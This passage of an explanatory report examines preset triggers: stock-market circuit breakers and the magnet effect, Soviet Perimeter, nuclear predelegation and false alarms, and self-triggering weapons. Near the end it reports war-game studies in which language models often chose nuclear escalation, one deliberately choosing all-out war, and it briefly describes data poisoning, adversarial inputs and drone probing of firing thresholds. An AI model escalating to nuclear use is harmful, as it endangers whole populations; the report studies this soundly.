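It is much less clear that the halts calmed anyone. The MWCB Working Group thought they had, because prices swung less afterward. The SEC approved the rules but called this evidence inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was almost no earlier trading to compare with, and prices normally settle after the first part of the morning. In some stocks, price swings grew after the halt. A study by the exchanges' own trade group, reported in Investment Executive, found that selling pressure eased after trading resumed, though the gap between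 buying and selling prices widened.

March 2020 also exposed a conflict between two triggers. At the time, stock index futures could fall no more than 5 percent in overnight trading. They hit that limit before all three morning halts, so traders could not tell from the futures whether shares would open down more than 7 percent. The futures exchange has since widened its limit to 7 percent. It also reopens futures trading five minutes before a share halt ends, to give investors some prices to go by.

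In April 2025, after President Trump announced broad tariffs, the S&P 500 fell about 6 percent in one day, not quite enough to halt trading. Since 2022 the exchanges have had to review the circuit-breaker rules after any fall of more than 5 percent, and to send the SEC a report within six months of any halt. The reviews give them a record of near misses, which air defense mostly lacks.

### China's four-day breaker

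Chinese shares crashed in the summer of 2015. The CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, lost 45 percent in three months. Regulators spent two weeks in September consulting the public on a circuit breaker and announced it on 4 December. A move of 5 percent in either direction would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 percent would end trading for the day. The rule took effect on 1 January 2016.

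On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the 5 percent threshold at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed at 1:27, and by 1:33 the index was down 7 percent and the market closed. On 7 January it crossed the first threshold at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed, according to *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* by Jian, Zhu and colleagues. That evening the exchanges suspended the breaker after four trading days in force.

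Analysts quoted in Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) thought the thresholds were too low and too close together. Evidence supports both complaints. In 2015 the CSI 300 traded more than 5 percent away from its previous close during 33 separate stretches, 25 of them below the close. The S&P 500 fell 7 percent or more within a day only 16 times between 1962 and early 2021. The two-percentage-point gap between the thresholds was even narrower than the gap that had caused trouble in New York in 1997, and American officials had published their analysis of that failure in 1998.

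A spokesman for the Chinese regulator said that the breaker was not the main reason for the slump, but that its negative effect outweighed its positive one. The breaker was probably not the only cause, since Chinese shares kept falling later in January, when it was no longer in place.

### The magnet effect

Some people suspected that China's circuit breaker had helped to trigger itself. Economists call this the magnet effect, the tendency of prices to move faster toward a trading-halt threshold as they near it. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) traces the idea to the late 1980s. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modeled it formally in 1994. In his model, people who have to sell for reasons of their own would normally spread their sales over time. If a halt looks likely, they sell early to avoid being unable to sell during it, and their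 combined sales make the halt more likely.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, worked out what happens when all investors foresee this and prices adjust. They compared the same model market with and without a breaker. The mechanism has four steps:

1. While the market is open, investors can hold risky positions, even with borrowed money, because they can sell as soon as the news turns bad.
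2. During a halt they cannot sell, so the same shares become riskier to own as a halt gets closer. Investors who have borrowed have to cut back before it starts.
3. Somebody has to own the shares they sell. The price drops until more cautious investors are willing to take them.
4. The drop brings the threshold closer, which gives the remaining holders more reason to sell.

In an invented example, the index is down 6 percent, and its change over the next ten minutes follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The chance that the index ends that period below the 7 percent threshold is 16 percent. Now suppose there is no new information about the companies, but nervous trading doubles the standard deviation. The chance rises to 31 percent. If the selling also lowers the average change by half a percentage point, the chance rises to 40 percent.

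In Chen and colleagues' model, a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall. It harms them when they trade mainly to share risk, because it stops them from doing so, and can help them when they trade mainly on irrational beliefs.

### Does it happen in real markets?

Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that Chen and colleagues checked the model against trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. For each moment, they measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As the distance shrank, prices swung more widely, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased, all as the model predicts.

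The magnet effect is hard to isolate because a market close to its threshold has already fallen a long way, and large falls make investors nervous with or without a breaker. A cleaner test would use the 3:25 p.m. cut-off. An index that is down 6 percent is one point from a halt at 3:20 but 14 points from one at 3:30. Any magnet effect should vanish in those ten minutes, leaving only ordinary fear. But falls of that size are so rare late in the day that the test would have very little data.

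The MWCB Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect in March 2020, arguing that the S&P 500 kept falling after each halt and settled at levels unrelated to 7 or 13 percent. This is some evidence against a pull toward 13 percent, but we can learn little from it about the approach to 7 percent, which took one second on 16 March. Only 18 March had a long approach to study.

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, examined nine halts in six countries that month by fitting a curve to trading activity before each. They found that before most of the halts, trading volume fell and the market became steadier close to the threshold. This contradicts the rush to sell that Chen's model predicts. One possible reason is that buyers also knew a halt was coming and preferred to wait for it.

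The Chinese evidence leans more toward a magnet effect, but the studies disagree about its form. Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, ran over 150,000 regressions on more than 30 million records of trades in individual shares. They found that a share was more likely to fall further as the market neared a threshold, and that the effect was larger at the 7 percent threshold than at the 5 percent one. This fits the theory, since being unable to trade until the next day (at 7 percent) is worse than being unable to trade for 15 minutes (at 5 percent). The result held after they allowed for each share's own daily price limit and for the tendency of falling prices to keep falling.

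Jian and colleagues studied index futures minute by minute and found no such drift. As the market approached the 5 percent level, a further fall was no more likely than before and ordinary price swings did not grow, but sudden price jumps became more likely. They detected jumps in 10 of 624 minutes (1.6 percent) over the four days with a breaker, compared with 13 of 2,700 minutes (0.5 percent) in the last ten trading days of 2015. As the market approached the level, traders were also in more of a hurry to trade, but the number of orders waiting to absorb their sales did not increase. In a control period without a breaker, when the index also moved far enough to have set one off, its distance from the 5 percent level did not predict jumps.

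The two studies differ partly because they measured different things. Jian and colleagues left out all trading after the first halt of each day, so their data exclude the approach to 7 percent, where Xiang and Lu found the strongest effect. Index futures may also behave differently from individual shares, some of which are hard to sell quickly. Xiang and Lu found risky and thinly traded shares were affected most.

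In 2015 data, the CSI 300 showed no tendency to keep moving toward 7 percent once it had passed 5 percent. China had no circuit breaker that year, so traders had no halt to fear, and the result cannot count against a magnet effect. If anything, it supports one, since it suggests that Chinese shares did not normally move from 5 to 7 percent without a breaker.

All the Chinese studies are limited because the four halts happened on only two days. Thirty million trades show in detail how people behaved on those days, but they cover very few approaches to a threshold, and more data cannot change that. Jian and colleagues write that there was no major economic news at the time, but a weak manufacturing survey came out on 4 January, the central bank set a lower exchange rate on 7 January, and a ban on share sales by large investors was due to expire on 8 January. Any of these could have caused selling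 that looks like a magnet effect.

A magnet effect is therefore likely but not proven in China, and the evidence for one in the United States is mixed. Sifat and Mohamad reach a similar conclusion about the wider literature. Most studies examine limits on single stocks because market-wide halts are rare, and many older studies used daily prices, which cannot show what happens in the last minutes before a halt.

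Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the trading halts failed to steady the market and delayed its adjustment to new information.

### Better places for the threshold

Hui Chen, the MIT economist who led the modeling work, told Vereckey that regulators had chosen their thresholds largely by "intuition and trial and error". He advises basing them on how much a market normally moves. If the typical daily move is 1 percent, a 5 percent fall is exceptional. If it is 2.5 percent and daily moves follow a bell curve, a 5 percent fall would occur on about six trading days a year, and a breaker set at that level would repeatedly interrupt ordinary trading.

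He also doubts that the price level alone is a good trigger. A large fall may be caused by a breakdown in the market or just by terrible news, and a halt helps much more with a breakdown. He saw no obvious signs of breakdown as prices neared the threshold in March 2020 and thinks the market would probably have coped without the halts. A better trigger might be a direct sign of disorder, such as a lack of buyers. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes halting trading when price swings reach a set size, and finds in a mathematical model that this weakens the magnet effect.

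### What carries over to weapons

The magnet effect arises because people hurry to act before a rule stops them. The same could happen in air defense. Suppose a battery will lose its authority to fire once more than 50 friendly aircraft are in the area. A crew that is unsure about a track and sees the count at 48 has a reason to shoot now. An enemy may also hurry to attack before a missile shield like Golden Dome leaves its peacetime setting. Both can happen even if the system doesn't cause its own trigger conditions, which is a separate danger.

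Keeping thresholds secret removes some of this risk, because nobody can race toward a threshold they don't know. But it also prevents the kind of outside checking that exposed the faults in the market rules. A navy could get some of the benefit of outside checking by reporting its thresholds and near misses to an independent body inside the government, as exchanges do with the SEC.

American exchanges set their circuit breakers by trial and error, a method poorly suited to automated defense systems. The exchanges revised their thresholds repeatedly over 24 years, usually after an event had shown that the old ones were wrong. They could do this because a mistaken halt loses investors some money and delays trading by 15 minutes, and an exchange can cancel a trade that should not have happened. An air force cannot set its missile criteria this way, because a mistake could shoot down one of its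 own jets. Learning would also be slow, as it has been for the exchanges, where prices reached a market-wide threshold on only five days between 1988 and 2022. Economists with a record of every trade still disagree about what happened on those days.

Incentives near a known threshold also differ between markets and war. Frightened investors push prices toward a halt that most of them would prefer to avoid, because each gains by selling first. A pilot attacking a ship gains by staying outside the firing criteria for as long as possible, so attackers would tend to avoid a threshold they know about. Knowing where a threshold is can therefore make it too easy to trigger in a market but too easy to evade in a war.

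## Have nuclear forces used preset triggers?

The Soviet Union and the United States both arranged in advance for other people to gain authority to launch nuclear weapons if an attack killed or cut off national leaders. The Soviet system, Perimeter, relied partly on sensors to detect this. Soviet officials also discussed a version that would launch with no human decision, but on the best public evidence they never used it. Both countries also built warning networks that could force leaders to decide within minutes whether to launch, and those networks gave false alarms several times.

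### Perimeter

In the 1970s Soviet planners feared that a surprise attack would kill their leaders and leave thousands of warheads with nobody to order a launch. The nuclear command expert Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, described their solution after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it. In his account it works like this:

1. In a crisis, the general staff, the highest military body, sends a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The station can then act without further orders.
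2. Instruments check for a break in communications with the general staff and for nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If they detect both, the equipment assembles a launch order, and a small team carries out some mechanical procedures.
4. A buried antenna sends the order to special command rockets as far as 600 miles away.
5. The command rockets launch automatically and fly over the missile fields for 30 minutes, transmitting signals that fire the nuclear missiles without help from local crews.

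On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. According to Blair, the first was a command rocket that relayed the launch order to the second, a long-range missile in Kazakhstan.

Blair's 1993 description leaves the small team little to decide, but in later accounts the team decides whether to launch. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer, visited Perimeter's deeply buried concrete spheres in the early 1980s, and West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that a handful of duty officers there might one day have had to decide whether to retaliate. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which cites David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, also describes the launch as up to a few people in a bunker. *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, a book extract in Engadget, adds that the officer responsible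 could be quite junior, and that the system would stay dormant as long as its links to the general staff worked.

In these later accounts, Perimeter resembles a weapon in semi-automatic mode, because nothing launches if the officers refuse or hesitate. But a junior officer who believed that bombs had destroyed Moscow might not refuse.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes more cautiously that the crew's degree of autonomy is unknown. He also describes 1980s Soviet documents about a fully automatic mode, which leaders would have activated in a "threatening period" after warning the adversary. The documents show that the idea lacked support among leaders and that the command system never operated this way.

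The name "Perimeter" may cause some of the confusion. Podvig uses it for the command rockets, a backup way to deliver an order. In an interview summarized by Rijmenants (2010), Vitalii Kataev, a former Soviet defense official, called the "dead hand" one of two triggers for those rockets. A writer can therefore be right that the rockets exist but wrong about what triggers them.

Little is certain about Perimeter today. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was still modernizing it and keeping it on alert. A 2009 Wired article, as summarized by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, reported that it was still operating, with a person in a bunker holding the launch button. Podvig thinks Russia's basic procedures are probably much like the Soviet ones but acknowledges that some have changed.

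### Eisenhower's advance instructions

American presidents gave subordinates advance authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, a practice called predelegation. President Dwight Eisenhower began in the mid-1950s with weapons for defending American territory against aircraft. The National Security Archive describes the permission to use them against incoming bombers as "almost automatic", but presidents set tighter limits elsewhere.

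Eisenhower then extended the idea to other nuclear attacks. He signed a general authorization in May 1957 and approved detailed instructions in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) published the instructions with some passages still secret. Those who received authority included the heads of the European and Atlantic commands and of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and long-range missiles.

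Commanders could act only after a major attack, and only if there was no time or no way to reach the president. The instructions listed a submarine firing missiles at the United States, a nuclear attack on its territory, and a major assault on large American forces abroad. Their authority lasted only until they could reach the president or a successor. The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* summarizes a February 1957 draft that limited commanders to necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report any use to the president immediately.

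These conditions left a lot to judgment, because a general has to decide whether an assault is "major", while a sensor is enough to detect an explosion. Burr also points out that the instructions did not clearly separate nuclear from conventional attacks overseas. The American commander in Europe could therefore have started a nuclear war himself if Soviet-led forces had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks alone.

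Eisenhower worked to tighten the wording so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He thought giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. Blair wrote in 1993 that versions of these arrangements lasted until at least the mid-1980s and presumably remained in effect.

According to Blair (2014), Soviet leaders automated retaliation instead of predelegating authority because predelegation conflicted with their tradition of central control. If Perimeter's duty officers made the final decision, the Soviet system was closer to Eisenhower's predelegation, since the officers also had authority that depended on conditions set in advance. But they would have received it only after leaders activated the system in a crisis, whereas Eisenhower's commanders had standing authority.

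### Launch on warning

A country with a launch-on-warning policy is prepared to fire its missiles after its sensors detect an attack but before the incoming warheads arrive. When the warning threshold is reached, no weapon is released until people decide to launch, and they must decide before the warheads land.

A Soviet land-based missile took about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and from the 1970s American satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes of warning. An older radar system gave only three to seven minutes of warning for missiles from submarines near the coast. Officers needed part of the warning time to check the alert. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, recalled that the president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

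*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), explains how the checks worked. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missiles, shared data with three other command posts. Their officers held one of three kinds of conference, each with more senior people than the last.

| Conference | Who took part | January 1979 to June 1980 |
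|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior leaders, including the president | 0 |

The duty officers thus examined a possible threat about once every four days, and every one was harmless. Hart and Goldwater accepted this as a consequence of using sensors sensitive enough not to miss a real launch. The low threshold was tolerable because crossing it only started a telephone conference.

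The Soviet Union set its thresholds differently, according to Podvig. In peacetime its equipment physically could not carry out a launch order. After a confirmed alarm, the leadership could issue a "preliminary command", which connected the system and authorized a reserve command post to act if the leadership was lost. The general staff would then normally wait until it detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. It could wait because it expected enough weapons to survive. By one Soviet estimate, 15 percent of the mobile launchers would survive an attack and could destroy 80 American targets.

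Blair disagrees and writes that the Soviets copied the American policy of launch on warning. Podvig's account is more detailed and rests partly on Soviet documents and interviews. He does agree with Blair that launch on warning was technically possible. Russian doctrine has openly mentioned the option since 2020, and the 2024 version extends it beyond ballistic missile attacks to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig cautions that this language may be meant to keep an attacker guessing and does not prove that Russia would prefer to launch on warning.

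### How errors crossed the threshold

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack used to test NORAD's computers appeared on the live warning display, showing more than 200 missiles coming from submarines. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter in a memo that officers at other command posts noticed inconsistencies within a minute (forwarded by Odom, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). Their satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles.

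According to Brown, a threat assessment conference dismissed the attack in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD took eight minutes after the test data first appeared. By then, ten fighters had taken off, along with the president's emergency command plane, which left without him. Gates recalled Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, saying that he was a minute away from calling the president when an aide told him the other warning systems showed nothing.

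The alarm of 3 June 1980 came from a failed chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD tested its communication lines by continuously sending the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. At 2:26 a.m. the Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later they showed more, and bomber crews started their engines.

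Officers soon doubted the data because the sensors showed no launches, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. A command plane in the Pacific still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because its launch was a preset step in the standard response to a threat assessment conference.

Three days later the error recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. A software change meant to catch the error had failed to identify it immediately, according to a memo published by the National Security Archive. NORAD then removed the missile numbers from the test message. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

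Soviet computers had similar failures. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centers an order to go on combat alert. Only one put its unit on alert, Podvig writes, because the others recognized the order as a mistake. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site ran training data during an official's visit without telling his superiors. The false report of a Chinese attack reached the general staff, and officers canceled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

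### What Petrov decided

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command center for the Soviet warning satellites when a computer reported five American missiles. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) says he had ten minutes to judge whether the attack was real. Sunlight on the tops of clouds had caused the false alarm.

Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. The satellite's visual picture did not confirm the launches, and ground radars showed nothing. He also knew that the system was new and unreliable, and he had trained to expect an American attack with far more than five missiles.

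People often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, but Podvig thinks this exaggerates the danger. The alarm had already gone up the chain of command automatically, and other officers there would probably have recognized it as false. At that stage, the leadership would at most have issued the preliminary command. Petrov's report still helped, and the preliminary command would have removed one of the barriers to a launch during a very tense autumn.

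Petrov's reasoning that five missiles were too few for a real attack would not be safe in every case. Blair cites declassified American studies which found that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the US leadership and destroy its means of sending orders. An officer who reasoned as Petrov did could therefore miss the kind of attack that Perimeter and predelegation were meant to survive. The lack of radar confirmation was better evidence of a false alarm because the radars worked independently of the satellite. The Patriot crews who shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 had no such independent check.

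### Do such triggers make war less likely?

Supporters argue that an enemy has less reason to attack the leadership if retaliation will follow anyway. Yarynich and another Soviet veteran, Zheleznyakov, also saw Perimeter as a restraint on their own side. According to the Wired article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Perimeter was meant to keep an overeager leader from launching too early in a crisis.

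The rule for when an air defense crew should wait for another look shows why this could work. Suppose that launching on a false alarm and failing to retaliate are equally bad, and that the next few minutes will show whether the attack is real. If waiting cuts the chance of retaliating by 80 percentage points, the leader should launch once the attack seems more than 56 percent likely. If a backup system reduces that loss to 5 points, the threshold rises to 95 percent. A mistaken nuclear launch is surely worse than failing to retaliate, which raises both thresholds, but a leader with the backup still has more reason to wait.

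Secrecy weakens the argument that the system could deter an adversary much more than the argument that it could calm Soviet leaders, who knew about it. Yarynich called it "utter stupidity" to hide the system, since it could deter only an adversary who knew it existed. Eisenhower's instructions also stayed secret, partly because his secretary of state feared that allies would try to restrict nuclear weapons or expel American forces if they found out.

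The main objection is that a false signal could meet the conditions. Requiring several conditions at once helps only if they fail independently. In an invented example, the explosion sensors and the communications check each have a one in 1,000 chance of giving a false indication during a crisis. If the false indications are independent, both occur in one crisis in a million. If whatever causes one also causes the other half the time, both occur in one crisis in 2,000. A single accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow could also meet both conditions, even if every sensor worked correctly. Podvig says Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate after one explosion, but a bunker crew could not have asked them.

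Brown told Carter after the 1980 alarms that more would come and that "human safeguards" would contain them. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officers might have reacted more strongly if the false data had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. Human safeguards did contain the alarms of 1979 and 1980, but that does not show how the same officers would have behaved under those conditions. Hart and Goldwater had the opposite worry, that stray data before a real attack could leave officers too confused to respond.

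### Promises to keep humans in control

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should retain control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 American and Chinese security experts proposed building on that principle, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). That month two American lawmakers, Ted Lieu and Ed Markey, urged President Trump to get Xi to commit to human control of launch decisions, in a letter quoted in The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026).

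After the Shenzhen summit in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding that covers military decisions more broadly. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), governments have found it fairly easy to disavow launches decided by AI but have not formally committed to renouncing them. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

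A promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control would rule out the automatic mode that Soviet officials discussed. It would still allow almost everything else described here, including launch decisions by a bunker crew cut off from Moscow, a general with advance instructions, or a president with a few minutes to respond to a computer warning. A promise not to launch on sensor warnings alone would restrict leaders more. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union largely followed such a rule without announcing it. Russia's published doctrine now permits such launches.

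## Can an automated system bring about the conditions that fire its own trigger?

Self-triggering means a system's own actions or emissions help produce the condition that fires its trigger. Warning computers and trading programs have done this by accident, and air defenses probably have too. As far as public records show, no deployed weapon has done it because doing so served its objective.

A false or avoidable trigger can arise in four ways:

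- The system's own signals or test data look like a threat.
- Other equipment on the same side produces something that looks like a threat.
- An enemy imitates a threat on purpose.
- The system does something lawful, and the other side reacts with a real threat.

In all four, the firing rule reacts to a measurement and takes no account of what caused it.

### Signals from the system itself

The clearest examples come from outside air defense. In 1979 and 1980, NORAD's computers reported Soviet attacks because of the command's own test data and test messages. In the flash crash of 2010, a program set the pace of its selling by trading volume. Other traders bought and resold its contracts among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

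Among weapons, the closest case is the Patriot system in the 1991 Gulf War. The US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* counts 20 detections of missiles that did not exist, some between real Iraqi attacks. Batteries did not fire every time, but they launched 22 interceptors at false targets according to one report, and an official admitted to 24. Patriot units fired about 158 interceptors during the war, so roughly one in seven was fired at a false target.

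The investigators found no such launches after 23 January, six days into the air campaign, and presumed that changes to Patriot's equipment and software had stopped them. If so, the cause was probably on the American side. One explanation at the time was electronic noise from American equipment. A radar antenna picks up some energy from the sides and rear, so the noise could have come from the battery's own machinery or from something parked nearby. Since the source isn't known, it isn't certain that a Patriot battery triggered itself.

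### Friendly equipment

Two radars that work well alone can together produce a false missile track. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports MIT professor Theodore Postol's theory that the false track of April 2003 arose this way. He suggested that Patriot radars had picked up signals from neighboring batteries and that the computers had matched the resulting false targets with real aircraft.

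A radar system counts each microsecond of delay in an echo as 150 meters of distance. If a radar picks up another radar's pulses bouncing off a passing jet, and the timing of the two radars drifts apart by 5 microseconds every second, the jet's apparent distance changes by an extra 750 meters per second. An ordinary aircraft can then appear to move as fast as a missile.

This fault is hard to find by testing one battery. Ten radars form 45 pairs, and the 62 American and allied batteries of 2003 formed 1,891. Only pairs within range of each other matter, but John Pike of GlobalSecurity.org told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together.

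A better-documented case involves a gun and dates from 25 February 1991, when the battleship USS Missouri was off Kuwait shelling Iraqi forces, with the frigate USS Jarrett nearby. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Jarrett (FFG-33)*, an Iraqi battery fired two Silkworm missiles at 4:52 a.m.; one fell into the sea, and HMS Gloucester then shot down the other.

The US Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* says the Missouri launched chaff during this engagement. The Jarrett was two to three miles off the battleship's port side with its Phalanx in automatic mode, and the gun fired a quick burst at the chaff. The Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit his ship. Most had lost their energy and left only dents, but one went through thin metal and a guest cabin. Nobody was hurt.

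Chaff protects a ship by giving a missile's radar something else to follow. It apparently worked here, since the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm* credits chaff and flares with confusing the missile's guidance. But the chaff also gave any other radar in the area a possible target, including the one on the Jarrett's gun.

TWZ gives a different account, in which the Jarrett's gun did not fire in the morning because the missile was out of range, and fired its burst that afternoon, after the Gloucester had left. Iraqi troops had blown up an oil well, and the British destroyer HMS Exeter saw the smoke and warned the other ships of a likely missile, though none was coming. The Missouri launched chaff, which fell between the battleship and the Jarrett and set off the Jarrett's gun. After the mistaken reading of the smoke, each step was a reasonable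 response to the one before.

The official account is closer to the event, but it relies on the executive officer's memory for the damage and gives no cause for the gun's firing beyond "for some reason". TWZ gives a more detailed sequence, largely from a history website. The Jarrett's official history omits the burst, so it can't settle the matter, but it does record that the frigate launched its own chaff during the morning attack. If the gun fired then, the Jarrett may have helped to trigger its own weapon, although the Department of Defense identifies the chaff involved as the Missouri's.

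The US Department of Defense also says that the gun "malfunctioned", but doesn't explain how. If the chaff met the gun's criteria for speed and direction, there was no fault to repair. The crew could have blocked the gun from firing toward the Missouri. This would have left only a small gap in the gun's coverage, since a 270-meter ship two miles away spans at most about five degrees of the horizon. But the gun could not have stopped a missile coming through that gap.

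### Decoys, ghost aircraft and probing

An enemy can create such signals deliberately. In the 1960s, the CIA's Project Palladium made nonexistent aircraft appear on Soviet radar screens. Its equipment received a radar's pulse, altered it and sent it back, and could simulate an aircraft of any size and speed. To imitate an aircraft approaching at 300 meters per second, the sender has to shorten the reply delay by 2 microseconds every second.

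The CIA wanted to gather information, not to make the Soviets waste missiles. According to *The CIA learned what the Soviets could and could not see*, Gene Poteat, the engineer in charge, saw the Soviet missiles in Cuba as a "golden opportunity" to measure how sensitive Soviet radar was. Americans listened for the Soviet reaction to each ghost, which also revealed how skilled the radar crews were.

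An enemy could use the same method to find a secret threshold. Suppose a ship's automatic rule covers only objects below some altitude between 0 and 1,000 meters. The enemy sends a drone at 500 meters. If the ship fires, the threshold is higher than that, and the enemy sends the next drone at 750. Each drone halves the remaining range, so six of them locate the threshold to within about 16 meters. The method needs a reaction that the enemy can observe, and it works best against a fixed rule, which produces the same reaction every time. A crew can spoil it by changing the threshold between patrols.

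Decoys can also draw fire. In 1982 Israel flew decoy drones over Lebanon's Bekaa Valley, and Syrian crews switched on their radars and fired at them, which exposed the batteries to attack. Those crews chose to fire, but an automatic mode would be at least as easy to provoke. A Phalanx gun's magazine holds about 1,550 rounds, enough for seven to ten bursts of two or three seconds. An enemy who sends ten cheap objects that meet the gun's firing criteria could therefore empty the magazine before the first real missile arrives.

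A more ambitious enemy might try to make a defense shoot its own side. It could jam the IFF replies of returning jets, so that each met the condition "no valid IFF reply", without having to imitate a missile. Scharre lists "enemy behavioral manipulation" among the possible causes of mass fratricide, which could happen because weapons of the same type share flaws and could all fail at once. The official findings on the shootdowns of 1988, 2003 and 2024 do not attribute any of them to such a trick.

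Software that learned from examples can be fooled in other ways. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns of data poisoning, in which an enemy slips misleading examples into the training data, and of adversarial inputs, which are signals or images made to confuse a classifier. Engineers may discover that a certain pattern of paint fools a classifier, but because nobody can read the criteria it learned, they can't be sure that a slightly different pattern won't fool it too.

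### Provoking a real threat

A defense system can also provoke a real attack. When a radar begins to track an aircraft closely, the pilot may reasonably expect a missile. In 2003 an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery for this reason. If an Iraqi pilot had fired a radar-homing missile at a battery in automatic mode, the battery would have launched at a real threat that its own radar had provoked.

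Two automated systems can set off a trigger by reacting to each other, even if both work as designed. Suppose country A's system switches on three tracking radars for every two it detects from country B, while B's switches on four for every five it detects from A. B starts with 10. A responds with 15, B with 12, and A with 18. After three more rounds, A has about 31. If B's system treats 30 tracking radars as the start of an attack, its trigger now fires.

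The exchange grows because the two response rates, 1.5 and 0.8, multiply to 1.2, which is more than one. If B had switched on only one radar for every two, the product would have been 0.75 and the exchange would have died away. Neither country could find the problem by testing its own system, because the problem also depends on the other country's rule.

### War games with language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied escalation by having three large language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both sides chose without seeing the other's choice, from 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

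The game is useful for thinking about mistaken shots because it included accidents, in which the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. The simulation told the model about the change but showed its opponent only the action. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of the games. Accidents twice turned an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war, while Gemini once chose all-out war deliberately.

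| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Threats seldom made the other side back down. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, which includes threats and alerts, and after 18 percent of moves at or above the level of tactical nuclear use. In the remaining cases the opponent may have escalated or stayed at the same level. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

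Time pressure seemed to matter greatly. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline (17 percent) and in all of its games with a deadline. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain part of the difference. The sample is also small, since each model played only 14 times, counting its game against a copy of itself twice.

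*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler design with far more data. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models answered every version of each question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Of the eight, the Chinese models ERNIE and GLM chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons least and most often, at 8 and 23 percent respectively.

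These rates count single answers, while Payne's count whole games, so Payne's much higher rates don't show that models become more aggressive when they respond to each other. A model that picks a nuclear option 10 percent of the time would do so at least once in 81 percent of 16-turn games, which is about the average length in Payne's tournament.

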